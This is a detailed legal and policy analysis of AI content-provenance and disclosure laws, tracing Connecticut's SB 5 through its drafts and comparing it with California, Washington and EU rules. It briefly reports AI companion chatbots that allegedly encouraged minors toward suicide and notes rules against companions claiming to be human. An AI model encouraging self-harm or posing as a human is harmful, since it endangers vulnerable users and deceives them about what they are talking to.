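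The last group was the makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, the manufacturer would have to offer users the option to include a hidden marker in what they record, and turn that option on by default. The marker would contain the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, as far as this is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications.

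This rule does the most to address missing marks, because it would add provenance data to real photographs. But a signing key is harder to protect in a camera than in a company's data center, because the camera's owner can tamper with the device. Young and colleagues consider high confidence impossible for conventional offline devices, and recommend that manufacturers build a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware, into each one. AB 853 does not require this. Older phones will also stay in use for years, so a video of a real flood filmed in 2028 may still have no mark.

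## 2024 to June 2026: how Connecticut's bills changed before enactment

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, wrote broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, both numbered Senate Bill 2, and both failed. His third attempt, SB 5, became law in 2026. Before then, he replaced a rule that would have let consumers detect marks on AI-made content with a narrower rule about the data in a file.

### The failed bills of 2024 and 2025

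The 2024 bill was mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It also contained a general requirement to tell consumers they were interacting with AI, except where this was obvious, much like the one Colorado enacted that year. Another section would have required developers to mark synthetic digital content (audio, images, text or video that AI produces or manipulates) so that consumers could detect it. The Senate passed the bill 24–12 in April 2024. Governor Lamont threatened a veto, and the House never voted on it.

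Maroney tried again in 2025 with a similar combination of rules. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, notes that senators amended the bill heavily after Lamont's administration objected to each state writing its own AI rules. According to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026), the bill also passed the Senate but collapsed when Lamont still threatened a veto, because he feared that too much regulation would hurt businesses and innovation.

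SB 5 was narrower from early on. By April 2026 it had no general requirement to tell people they were dealing with AI, only notice requirements for AI companions and automated hiring tools. Its rules on automated decisions covered employment but not lending or housing. Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps businesses adopt AI, praised this as a "smart, focused approach" in testimony summarized in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). The bill still included the duty to mark synthetic content.

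### Section 15 of the committee version

The legislature's General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chairs, approved its version of SB 5 on March 16, 2026. Section 15 of that version (Connecticut General Assembly, *sSB5 File No. 338*, 2026) would have applied from October 1, 2027 to any developer that did business in Connecticut and whose AI could generate synthetic digital content. The section set no minimum number of users, so a two-person company with 200 customers would have had the same duty as Google.

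The developer had to ensure that its system's outputs were "marked and detectable as synthetic digital content". The mark had to be in place by the time anyone other than the content's creator first saw or heard the content. Consumers had to be able to detect the mark, and it had to meet any applicable accessibility requirements. The committee's stated reason was that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated content from other content. Its report describes the rule as "digital watermarking", although section 15 did not mention watermarks.

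The duty did not apply to content that:

- consisted only of text
- someone published to inform the public on a matter of public interest
- was unlikely to mislead a reasonable person

The disclosure requirement also did not apply to AI that only helped with standard editing, that did not substantially alter the input, or that authorities lawfully used to detect or prosecute crimes. Works that were evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still needed a disclosure, but it had to be made in a way that did not spoil the work. The maker of an animated film could perhaps have put it in the credits instead of over the picture.

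Section 15 did not set a penalty or name an enforcer. According to NetChoice, the Attorney General's February 2026 advisory explains that CUTPA already covers deepfakes that deceive consumers, so he might still have acted against some unmarked fakes. But he would have been acting against the deception, and a developer that only left out the marks might have faced no consequence.

### What the committee borrowed from the EU

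Much of this wording comes from Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Both texts require outputs to be marked and detectable, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Both also make an exception for standard editing. The committee did not copy Article 50's general rule that people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

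Article 50 requires providers, the companies that make AI systems, to mark outputs "in a machine-readable format". Deployers, the organizations and professionals that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. The softer rule for art is part of the deployers' duty, which makes sense because a deployer knows whether it is making satire or a news report.

The committee made the developer responsible for both parts, and the developer has to mark a file before anyone has decided how to use it. The company behind an AI image generator can't know whether a user will put a picture of a flooded street in a comic novel or pass it off as news. A cautious developer would probably have marked everything, so the exceptions for art and harmless content would have been of little use to it.

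The committee also left out the words "in a machine-readable format" and added that consumers must be able to detect the mark. This could have meant a visible label on every picture, or a hidden marker that the public could read with a free tool. The EU's wording for providers is much clearer on this point.

The EU requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Connecticut's committee version instead exempted material published for that purpose, including images and video. A developer could have tried to use this exemption for a fake video of a flood posted as news, though a court might well have ruled that a fake video does not inform the public.

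The EU exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input data provided by the "deployer". The committee version has "developer" instead, which looks like a copying mistake. The person who uploads a photo for editing is normally a user, not the developer, so read literally, the exception would rarely have applied.

### What witnesses told the committee

The draft already contained the phrase "marked and detectable" when the committee held its hearing on March 4. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) pointed out that the bill defined neither word, so businesses could not tell whether they needed a visible disclosure, embedded metadata or both. The group welcomed the exceptions but thought companies would struggle to apply them. It also worried that a standard tied to the "state of the art" would keep changing, so a regulator could later fault a company for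 a method that had seemed adequate when the company chose it.

CCIA had a good point about the missing definitions, but better drafting could have fixed the problem. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, considered any watermarking requirement premature because the technology was still developing, so redrafting could not have resolved its objection.

The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* accepts the aim of protecting people from content made to look authentic, but warns that the bill's language could restrict AI in clinical reports, radiology imaging and 3D modeling. For example, a developer whose software used AI to sharpen a scan might have had to mark the result as synthetic. The exception for content unlikely to mislead might have covered the scan, but a hospital would not want to depend on that. The Connecticut Bankers Association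 was also concerned about effects on its members' operations.

In the committee's summary of the hearing testimony, John Murphy, who teaches digital media at the University of Connecticut, is the only supporter of the bill who singles out the marking rule. He favored clear identification of synthetic content. Other supporters concentrated on chatbots, jobs, whistleblowers and training. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, praised the bill's transparency measures in general, but its detailed requests were about other sections.

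### Maroney's rewrite of section 15

In April, Maroney offered a series of "strike-all" amendments, each of which replaced the bill's entire text. The first by number, the Connecticut General Assembly's *General Assembly Amendment LCO No. 4063* (2026), was 61 pages long. The next, the Connecticut General Assembly's *SB 5 Amendment LCO No. 4261* (2026), was 69 pages long and had an entirely different section 15, which required provenance data instead of detectable marks. The Senate adopted a third, LCO 4418, and the enacted section 15 takes the same approach as LCO 4261.

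| | Committee version | Section 15 after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Any developer doing business in the state | Makers of public image, audio or video generators with more than one million users a month |
| What they must do | Mark outputs and make them detectable as synthetic | Include provenance data and make it hard to remove, as far as commercially and technically reasonable |
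| Who must be able to perceive the mark | Consumers, by the time they first encounter the content | Nobody without software, but the data must let a consumer assess whether the maker's system was the source |
| Exceptions | Text, public-interest material, content unlikely to mislead, standard editing and some police work, with a lighter rule for art | In LCO 4261: business-to-business use, video games, minor edits, and tools that only upscale, reduce noise or compress |
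| Start of the duty | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 |
| Enforcement | None specified | Attorney General, under CUTPA |

Maroney had in effect replaced a European model with a Californian one. The term "covered provider" and the threshold of one million monthly users closely follow California's AI Transparency Act, and the exception for video games resembles California's too. But he left out California's requirements that providers offer users a free detection tool and a visible label.

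The amendment gave several of the bill's critics much of what they wanted. It clarified for developers what "marked" meant by defining provenance data and naming the C2PA standard as one way to protect it. It also addressed hospitals' concern about scans by limiting the rule to systems open to consumers for personal use and exempting business-to-business sales. The rule no longer covered small developers.

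In a May 6 letter, NetChoice still asked Lamont to veto the bill. It argued that the provenance rule does not align with federal guidance or emerging international standards. The letter does not identify a conflict, and the objection is hard to reconcile with a rule that names the leading industry standard for provenance.

Viewers lost the most from the rewrite. Under the committee version, someone who saw an AI-made flood video would often have had a right to a mark they could detect without special software. Under the rewritten rule, they need software that reads the file, and a video from a small developer's generator will have no mark. However, the committee version had wide exceptions and no penalty, while the rewritten duty starts a year earlier, requires marks that resist tampering, and has an enforcer.

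Complaints from industry and hospitals probably influenced the rewrite, because it matches them closely. But Lamont's earlier veto threats also gave Maroney a strong reason to write a rule that businesses could accept, so it isn't certain which argument persuaded him.

### The companion notice, from hourly to conditional

The committee version required operators of AI companions to tell users that they were communicating with an AI companion and not another person, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April 2 analysis. Operators had to give this notice at the start of each day's interaction and at least hourly during continuous use. The rule covered adults as well as children, and it applied even if nobody could have mistaken the companion for a human.

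Supporters wanted these protections because of deaths they linked to chatbots. Senate President Pro Tempore Martin Looney and the Senate Democrats cited a murder-suicide in Greenwich and minors whose AI companions had encouraged them to attempt suicide. Murphy wanted the bill to go further by making the disclosure persistent and adding reminders to take a break.

CCIA thought the hourly notices could backfire. It compared them to website cookie notices, which people see so often that they stop reading them, and suggested that users might even keep an app open longer. It also argued that timing the notices and redesigning screens would cost small companies proportionally more. The letter cites no study of chatbot notices, and its only support for the prediction that they could backfire is the comparison with cookie notices.

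LCO 4261 rewrote this rule too, and legislators changed it again before the final vote.

| | Committee version | LCO 4261 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the operator owes a notice | Always | If a reasonable user would believe the companion is human | Same as LCO 4261 |
| Timing | Start of each day's use, then hourly | Permanently visible, or at the start and then hourly for minors and every three hours for adults | Same as LCO 4261 |
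| What it must disclose | That the companion is AI and not another person | That the companion is AI and not another human being | That the companion is AI |
| Consequence of a violation | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Up to $1,000 for each violation | Violation of CUTPA |

If an adult talked to an AI companion that seems human for three and a half hours, the committee version would have required at least four notices, one at the start and one for each full hour. The Act requires one at the start and another within three hours, or a single written notice that stays on the screen throughout. Operators can therefore choose Murphy's persistent notice, and CCIA's members don't have to interrupt adults as often as the committee version would have required.

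The new condition went against what several other witnesses had asked for. The committee version already had a "reasonable person" exception in its rules on hiring tools. The Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, had called that standard too subjective and wanted workers to get a notice every time. Connecticut Voices for Children had warned of an "obviousness loophole" in the same rules. Maroney kept the exception for hiring and added a similar test for AI companions.

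However, his amendment also added a protection by barring AI companions from claiming to be human. No such rule appears in the research office's analysis of the committee version. A user who sincerely wants to know whether a companion is human probably benefits more from an honest answer than from another hourly reminder.

The definition of a companion changed as well. The committee version covered any AI model that simulated human conversation, with exceptions for customer service and for tools designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. LCO 4261 also required that the AI be able to sustain a relationship across interactions. It excluded customer service chatbots unless they both sustained a relationship and produced output likely to create emotional attachment. Under the Act, that exclusion instead depends on whether the business markets the chatbot to consumers as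 a companion. This test is much easier for a business to meet, because it controls its own marketing but can't control whether a customer becomes attached to a support bot.

The final text also excludes narrow, task-specific tools, unless their primary function is to discuss mental health. It likewise excludes a company that licenses its AI model to another business, to the extent that the company does not solely decide how users will encounter the model. A start-up that builds a companion app on a licensed model is therefore normally responsible for the notice.

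### The votes and the signature

The Senate took up the bill on April 21. Maroney's amendment also added measures from other bills, including two that Lamont backed: one on a program for testing AI products under relaxed rules and one on social media and chatbots for young people. Maroney said little time remained in the session, "so we're trying to combine where we can."

PPC Land, drawing on reporting by the news site CT Mirror, describes a debate that lasted hours. Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on the General Law Committee, spent about the first hour asking Maroney to explain the bill section by section. Senator Rob Sampson complained that he had only just received the text, which he called "the third or fourth" strike-all in about 24 hours. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for S.B. No. 5* (2026), the official bill history, lists three amendments, which roughly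 matches his count. The haste may explain why some outsiders lost track of which text had passed.

In the debate, Senator Henri Martin wanted a simpler bill, Senator Tony Hwang feared a "roadblock" for business, and Senate Minority Leader Stephen Harding thought the federal government should handle the subject. In their quoted remarks, these opponents did not defend the old marking rule or attack the new one. In response, Senator Saud Anwar cited the case of a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him, and Looney argued that history would not favor those who wanted to wait. The Senate passed the bill 32–4.

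This time the governor did not threaten a veto. His spokesperson, Cathryn Vaulman, praised the bill for providing "helpful clarity" and promoting safety "in specific use cases". That wording suggests that Lamont, who had opposed the bill's predecessors, accepted SB 5 because it regulated particular uses of AI and included proposals of his own. The House, which had declined to take up the 2025 bill, passed the Senate's text 131–17 on May 1.

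Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the official history, and his office announced it on June 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026) gives May 11 as the signing date, but that is when the bill received its Public Act number, three days before it reached the governor.

Two separate bills dealt with harmful deepfakes. Lamont signed HB 5312, which covers synthetic intimate images, on May 26 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*, 2026). The Judiciary Committee reported favorably on HB 5342, which covers election deepfakes, on April 17 (PolicyRisk, *Connecticut HB 05342*, 2026), but there is no sign that it became law.

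### Summaries that describe the wrong version

Some published accounts of SB 5 still describe the committee version. PPC Land's article on the Senate vote correctly reports that Maroney had replaced the whole bill, but then describes the old text, including the October 2027 marking duty, the hourly companion notice and the penalty of $15,000 a day.

The same mistake appeared in legal advice after the bill became law. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) told businesses that developers must ensure that synthetic content is "marked and detectable as such" in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a June 2 alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. They listed the old exceptions for text, standard editing and art, and dated the signing to May 29. They gave the bill's length as 74 pages, which matches the enacted text, so they may have updated the page count but not the summary. Mondaq's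 *Bipartisan Support for AI Regulation in Connecticut*, written while the bill awaited Lamont's signature, is vaguer but lists "AI content detection" among its subjects.

Relying on the Holland & Knight alert might have led a small developer to spend money on labels that Connecticut does not require, or a large one to put a visible label on its videos but leave out the provenance data, an omission that would break the law from October 1, 2026. The quickest way to spot the error is to look for the phrase "marked and detectable", which comes from the committee version. The Act uses "provenance data" instead.

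## From October 2026: Connecticut's provenance rule in detail

Section 15 of the Act has applied since October 1, 2026, in the form Lamont signed. On June 2 he also signed HB 5222, a companion bill that changed other parts of the Act, as Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* explains. That bill, now Public Act 26-100, repealed sections 1 and 33 of the Act but left section 15 unchanged (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The subscription rule in section 1 therefore never took effect. A narrower rule replaced it on October 1, covering only subscriptions to image, audio or video generators with more than one million monthly users.

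In a June 1 alert, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gave October 1, 2027 as the start of the provenance rule. That was the date in the committee version, and a large provider that waited until then to comply would already be breaking the law.

### Who counts as a covered provider

Section 15 applies only to a "covered provider". This means any person, including a company, that "creates, codes or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that has more than one million users per month and that consumers can publicly access for personal use. Government agencies are exempt.

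The million users can live anywhere. "Consumer" means a Connecticut resident, but the threshold is based on "users", which section 15 neither defines nor limits to the state. An app with three million users worldwide exceeds the threshold even if only 20,000 are in Connecticut. Residence matters only for the condition about public access, so a company that blocked everyone in Connecticut from its app would have no duty.

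Section 15 also doesn't require the maker to do business in Connecticut. Legislators included that condition in several other parts of the Act, and added it when they reused the million-user test in Public Act 26-100. As written, the rule covers a free app whose overseas maker sells nothing in the state, although that maker might dispute a Connecticut court's power over it.

Section 15 doesn't say whether someone who opens an app but never makes a picture counts as a user, or which month's count applies. If an app reached 1.4 million users in November and fell back to 600,000 by January, the duty would start and then stop under a literal reading. A company near the threshold would be wise to keep marking its files, since it can't go back and mark those that users have already downloaded.

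The threshold also applies to each system, not to the company as a whole. A company with four generator apps, each with 400,000 users, has 1.6 million users but may have no system above the threshold. However, if all four apps run on the same AI model, the Attorney General could argue that the model is the system. The Act defines a generative AI system as "any technology" that does certain things, which could describe a model, an app or the two together.

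### Generating and materially altering

The technology must use machine learning to generate images, audio or video. The definition also includes "any system" that uses deep learning, natural language processing or similar techniques, which could arguably cover a text-only chatbot. That would make no practical difference, because both duties in section 15 apply only to audio, images, video and combinations of them.

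The rule is harder to apply when a chatbot writes a short program that draws a bar chart. Ordinary software draws the chart, but the AI model determined what it would show. Section 15 doesn't settle whether machine learning "generated" that image.

A provider must mark content that its system materially alters as well as content that it creates. To materially alter something is to "substantially alter the data" in it. The definition leaves out minor modifications that do not significantly change the content or meaning that people perceive, and gives these examples:

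- changes in brightness, contrast or color, and saturation
- sharpening, denoising and removing background noise from audio
- filters
- cropping, resizing and scaling
- format conversion and resampling

The Future of Privacy Forum says this distinction helps focus the rule on more meaningful AI edits, and for most edits it should. But cropping can remove the police officer from a photo of an arrest, and some AI filters can make a face look thirty years older. The grammar of the exclusion allows two readings. A company could argue that every item on the list is always minor, because the word "any" comes before the list. The better reading is that the items are examples of edits that don't change the meaning, so a crop or filter that does change it falls outside the exclusion.

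Small edits with large effects cause the opposite problem. Someone might upload a photo of a receipt and have an AI system change $40 to $400. The edit changes what the photo proves but very little of its data, and the definition starts from whether the system substantially altered the data. A court would probably care more about the edit's effect than the number of pixels changed, but the provider could argue from the wording that the definition doesn't cover the edit.

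### The duty to include provenance data

The first duty is to put provenance data in the content so that a consumer can assess whether the provider's own system created or materially altered the content. California's 2024 law listed four items that the data must contain. The Act has no such list, so a company could in principle comply with much less than a full C2PA record.

A bare tag reading "AI-generated" would not comply, because consumers must also be able to assess whose system made the picture. Several law firms' summaries omit this detail. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*, for example, describes data that let consumers assess whether generative AI created or altered the content, and Morrison Foerster's summary is similar. A company that followed either summary might leave its name out of the data.

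However, section 15 doesn't require the data to distinguish creation from alteration. A file could truthfully record that a company's system "created or altered" a picture of a flooded street without showing whether the system invented the whole scene or added water to a real street. A C2PA record would normally show the difference.

The provider must do all this only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", a phrase that the Act does not define. In the first duty, it limits how far the provider must go. For example, a live voice assistant streams sound to the listener and may never produce a file that could hold metadata, so its maker could say that including metadata is not technically reasonable, though a watermark in the sound might still be. The commercial limit matters most to a company with many users and little money, such as a start-up with four employees whose free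 app has two million users.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine paraphrases the limit as "to the extent technically feasible", and Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* uses "where commercially and technically feasible". Feasible is a tougher standard than reasonable, because something can be possible and still cost more than a sensible business would spend on it. Under the enacted wording, the start-up can at least make that argument.

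### The duty to make the data hard to remove

The provider must also use "commercially and technically reasonable methods" to make the data difficult to tamper with, remove or disassociate from the content. A provider doesn't have to use the strongest protection available, and it doesn't break the rule just because a skilled attacker defeats its protection. But it can't choose a method that offers no protection, such as a plain text note in the metadata that anyone can edit.

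Section 15 names one method, the C2PA standard, after the words "including, but not limited to". Lawyers usually read such words as introducing an example, which would let a provider use C2PA, a watermark or something else that works. The words could also be read more strictly, to mean that C2PA must be among the reasonable methods a provider uses. The first reading fits better, because C2PA may not suit every kind of content, and legislators could easily have said so if they wanted to make it compulsory.

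Following the C2PA standard is good evidence of compliance, because the legislature put the standard on its list of reasonable methods. It is not an official safe harbor, since using the standard doesn't automatically count as compliance under the Act. However, a screenshot doesn't preserve the C2PA record.

The word "disassociate" makes this more awkward for providers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) omits it from its plain-language summary, which mentions only tampering and removal. A screenshot leaves the original file intact but produces a copy of the picture that is no longer connected to the data, which is close to the ordinary meaning of disassociating them. If the Attorney General pressed this point, a provider that used only metadata would have to explain why adding a watermark was not reasonable, which gets harder as more of its competitors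 add one.

### What the exceptions remove

Under one of the exceptions, a provider does not have to include information about an identified or reasonably identifiable person in the data, so the file need not name the user who typed the prompt or anyone who appears in the picture. A company could still write each user's account name into every file without breaking section 15, though privacy law might restrict this.

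A provider also does not have to disclose trade secrets, information that other laws protect, or confidential or proprietary information about the "design or use" of its system. The last exception could reasonably cover a user's prompt. Read very broadly, it could also cover the fact that the system made a particular picture, since that is information about how someone used the system. A court would be unlikely to read it that broadly, because the exception would then nullify the rule.

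Section 15 also doesn't apply to business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution of a generative AI system. An advertising agency that makes a poster under a business contract with a generator's maker may therefore receive an unmarked file and can show the poster to the public.

Products that "solely" provide video games or interactive experiences are also exempt, including those that let people browse and buy things virtually. A furniture shop's app that generates a picture of a sofa in a virtual living room would be an example. The Act does not define an interactive experience, but its references to games and shopping suggest that the term is too narrow to cover an image generator, even though typing prompts is interactive. A game that also let players generate and download pictures of anything they liked might lose the exemption, because it would no longer be solely a game.

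The last exemption is for systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. When an AI upscaler enlarges a blurry face from a security camera, it has to invent the missing detail, and the result may look like a clear photo of the wrong person. Section 15 does not require any mark on the enlarged image.

### Five cases

The clearest case is an image app with three million monthly users that is open to anyone and runs on its maker's own model. The maker must put provenance data in every picture the app creates, not only those made by paying users or by people in Connecticut. A signed C2PA record that names the maker, together with a watermark, would be a strong way to comply. The rule is less clear about old pictures. Section 15 doesn't expressly require a provider to go back and mark pictures its system made before October 1, but a user might download a picture in December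 that the app made in August and stored in an online gallery. It is safer to add the data at download.

If a user crops one of those pictures in another company's photo editor, the editor may discard the data. The user has no duty under section 15, and neither does the editor's maker for a simple crop. The image app's maker has complied as long as it used reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove.

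The result is different if the user crops the picture inside the image app and the app exports a file with no provenance data. The maker's system still created the picture, and a smaller piece of it is still AI-made, so it doesn't help the maker much that cropping is not a material alteration. The maker would also be removing data that it has a duty to make difficult to remove. A real holiday photo that someone uploads only to crop needs no mark.

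The third case is a cloned voice. A user uploads thirty seconds of a relative's speech to a voice service with two million users, and the service reads a new script in that voice. Because the service created the recording, the service's maker must include provenance data in it. The data need not identify the relative or the user.

If the user then plays the recording over the phone, the listener gets no file and so can't check its metadata. A watermark might survive the call, and might be readable if the listener recorded it, but section 15 doesn't expressly require a mark that durable. Whether the section requires one anyway depends on whether audio watermarking is commercially and technically reasonable. OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to supported audio on July 31, 2026, which makes it difficult for another large voice company to argue that watermarking isn't reasonable. If the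 user had only removed traffic noise from a real recording, no duty would arise. If the user had changed "I did" to "I didn't", whether a duty arose would again depend on what it means to substantially alter the data.

The text is least clear about cases like an app with 800,000 users that is built on another company's image model. If the app counts as the system, its maker is under the threshold. The company that made the model may have many millions of users across all the apps that run on it, so it could well be a covered provider. But it licensed the model to another business, and section 15 does not apply to business-to-business licensing.

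The Attorney General could answer that the exception protects only the dealings between the two companies. A person who uses the app to make a birthday card is not a business, and the licensed model did create the picture. That is a fair reading of the words, but the licensing exception would then cover almost nothing, because the duties apply to pictures, sound and video, and a license by itself produces none of these. So the exception probably means that the model's maker is not responsible for what people create through the licensed app, and that neither company has to mark the birthday card.

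If the app later passes one million users, its maker would probably become a covered provider. The phrase "codes or otherwise produces" is broad enough to include the maker even if it wrote only an interface and not the generative technology. Before then, the gap matters less when the model's maker adds marks anyway. According to OpenAI, images made through its API, the connection that outside developers use, include both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. But unlike California, Connecticut does not require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add these marks, so the small app could strip the metadata without violating section 15.

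The maker of a text-only chatbot has no duty under section 15, even if the chatbot has 100 million users. If the maker adds a button that reads the answers aloud in a synthetic voice, the system then generates audio. The maker would have to include provenance data in that audio, as far as is reasonable, but not in the on-screen text.

### Whether someone must supply a reader

The Act requires data that lets a consumer assess a picture's source, but it does not require anyone to supply the software for reading that data. This combination has two possible interpretations.

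On a strict reading, the data "allow" an assessment only if an ordinary Connecticut resident can make one. The provider would have to make sure that the public can get a usable tool for reading the data, and publish its own if nobody else had. The mention of a consumer supports this reading. Provenance data are by definition meant to verify where content came from, so the extra words would add very little if only the company's engineers needed to be able to read the data.

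Under the lenient reading, the same words describe only the data, which must let anyone able to read them learn whether the provider's system made the picture. The provider does not have to make sure people have the software to read them. The bill's history gives this reading some support, because legislators left out both California's free detection tool and the committee version's requirement that consumers be able to detect the mark. Morrison Foerster treats the tool as one way California's law, as it then stood, went further than Connecticut's. The limit of what is commercially and technically reasonable also applies here, so a provider could argue that releasing a reader for its watermark is unreasonable because it would help people remove the watermark.

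The disagreement hardly matters for a C2PA record, because a consumer can already check it with a free public tool. However, a company that uses only a private watermark and keeps the decoder to itself would comply under the lenient reading but not the strict one.

The strict reading is more convincing for that company. A resident who has to ask the company whether it made a picture is relying on the company's answer and can't assess anything from the data in the file. But if every provider must supply a reader, it is hard to explain why Connecticut left out California's tool requirement. The most natural compromise is that a reader must be available to the public, whoever supplies it. A provider could then either use a public format or publish its own reader.

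Even that compromise doesn't settle how the rule applies to a screenshot. Suppose a company includes a C2PA record, which anyone can read, and adds a private watermark. The original file satisfies the first duty. A screenshot loses the C2PA record and keeps only the watermark, which the person holding it can't read. The company could argue that it included readable data and that the watermark was extra protection. The Attorney General could reply that a mark nobody outside the company can read does not keep the data associated with the picture in any useful sense. Section 15 has no clear answer, and only a court could give a binding one, if the Attorney General brought a case.

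### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's public checker does more than the lenient reading would require. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's verification page, and the tool looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. It detects only OpenAI's own marks, which would be a serious limitation for someone who wanted to know whether a picture was AI-made at all, but the question in section 15 is only whether the content came from this provider's system.

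Developers can build the same check into their own products. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" as the issuer of an image's C2PA record, along with the model and the time it made the image, but does not name a user. The sample also shows that no SynthID watermark was found, so a program that relied on the watermark alone would have missed that the image was AI-generated. For audio, the tool returns only a SynthID result. If Connecticut required C2PA for every kind of content, a provider that marked its audio only with a watermark would not comply, which is a practical reason to prefer the reading that treats C2PA as an example.

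OpenAI's wording for a positive result is slightly looser than the statute's. According to its help page, a signal indicates that an OpenAI tool "likely processed" the content. Under the Act, the question is whether the system created or materially altered it. A real photo that a system only brightened has also been processed, so a consumer who got a positive result for it might wrongly conclude that the scene was fake.

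Most of these changes came before section 15 took effect. OpenAI opened the checker for images in May and extended it to audio on July 31. On October 5, four days after section 15 took effect, OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union, which section 15 does not require. OpenAI said it was doing this to comply with the EU AI Act.

Section 15 covers video, but OpenAI's checker supports only images, audio and PDFs. A Connecticut resident who wanted to check a video from an OpenAI system would need a general C2PA reader, which wouldn't help if the provenance record had been lost before the video reached them.

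## August to December 2026: one AI image generator under the laws of several states

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, two months before Connecticut's provenance rule. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect the same day. A company with a popular image generator therefore had two new sets of marking rules to follow in August and a third in October, with Utah's and Washington's due early in 2027.

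The EU's marking rule is the broadest of these, because it covers text as well as images, audio and video. To help companies comply, the European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice. In their first draft, from December 2025, the experts said no single marking method was good enough. They wanted companies to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, and to give the public a free way to check a file. Under Connecticut's wording, a company could argue that one method is enough. But a company that already uses both for its European customers will struggle to argue that doing so in Connecticut is unreasonable.

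### California's rewrite in September

Senate Bill 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) replaced much of California's new law within nine weeks. It became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect at once because legislators passed it as an urgency statute. Summaries of California law from before October are therefore out of date on several basic points, including who has to comply.

The biggest change is that the threshold of one million monthly users is gone, so anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can access in California is now a covered provider. A student who puts an image generator online for 500 people must mark its pictures, just as Google must. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the exemption for entertainment has also narrowed to cover only games.

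The hidden marker must still convey the four details listed in the 2024 act, and now must show whether the system created the content or only altered it. SB 1000 removes the earlier doubt about real photographs edited with AI by requiring a marker for anything the system "created or altered, except by minor modification".

California's list of minor modifications is similar to Connecticut's, but California exempts every edit on its list and requires a marker for all others, regardless of how the edit affects the meaning. If someone uses an AI system to change $40 to $400 on a photo of a receipt, California clearly requires a marker, while Connecticut's wording leaves it unclear whether one is required.

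California no longer requires companies to offer users a visible label. Legislators said they dropped the requirement because conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. For example, a picture could have the words "AI-generated" in the corner and a hidden record showing that a camera took it. Dropping the requirement does little about this problem, since anyone can add or crop out a few words with ordinary software. But it removes one of the main differences between the two states, because Connecticut never required a visible label.

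The AI detection tool has become a "disclosure verification tool", with much the same functions. The main change is that a company can now send its users to somebody else's tool, if that tool meets the same requirements, can read the company's marks and is easy to find from the generator. That should help the student with 500 users, who could not reasonably be expected to build one.

Companies could already limit access to the tool for security reasons, and may now also limit it to prevent malicious use. The limits must be reasonable, and a company cannot make people provide personal information to use the tool unless the law strictly requires it.

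SB 1000 also changes what happens when a business, such as a greeting-card company, licenses a generator and disables the markers. Once the generator's maker knows, it has 72 hours to either end the license or notify the card company. After a notice, the card company has 96 hours to restore the markers or stop using the system, and must report which it did. If it doesn't report back or says it did neither, the maker must report it to the Attorney General. The law is weakened by not requiring makers to monitor their licensees, because a maker that doesn't check will seldom know that the markers have been disabled.

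The rewrite adds one exemption, for assistive technology such as an app that speaks for people who have lost their voice. The exemption lasts until January 1, 2029, after which these systems must add markers that identify them as assistive. A company that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. The ordinary penalty has not changed. Any lawsuit filed before the rewrite must end if the company's conduct would be legal under the new text, so companies can no longer be penalized for failing to offer a visible-label option.

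SB 1000 does not amend the sections that AB 853, the 2025 amendment, added for online platforms, websites that offer AI models for download, and makers of cameras and phones, so their later compliance dates still apply. According to TechInformed, the platforms and download sites must comply from January 1, 2027, and the device makers from January 1, 2028.

### Washington's law and its resemblance to Connecticut's

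Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's House Bill 1170 on March 24, 2026. He had asked legislators for a bill to curb AI-generated misinformation, according to *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026). The law takes effect on February 1, 2027 (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170*, 2026).

Connecticut's section 15 is very likely based on Washington's law. Washington's legislators finished work on that law on March 11, about a month before Senator Maroney replaced Connecticut's marking rule. Both laws limit the duty to what is "commercially and technically reasonable". They list the same minor edits in the same order, and both exempt virtual shopping, business-to-business licensing and systems used only for upscaling. The Californian features of Connecticut's rule, such as the million-user threshold,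 probably also came through Washington's law.

The comparison helps explain some unclear wording in Connecticut's law. For example, its definition of generative AI could arguably cover a text-only chatbot. Washington's version is a single sentence covering technology that uses machine learning, including natural language processing, *to generate images, audio or video*. Connecticut's drafters split that sentence into two parts, which probably created the ambiguity.

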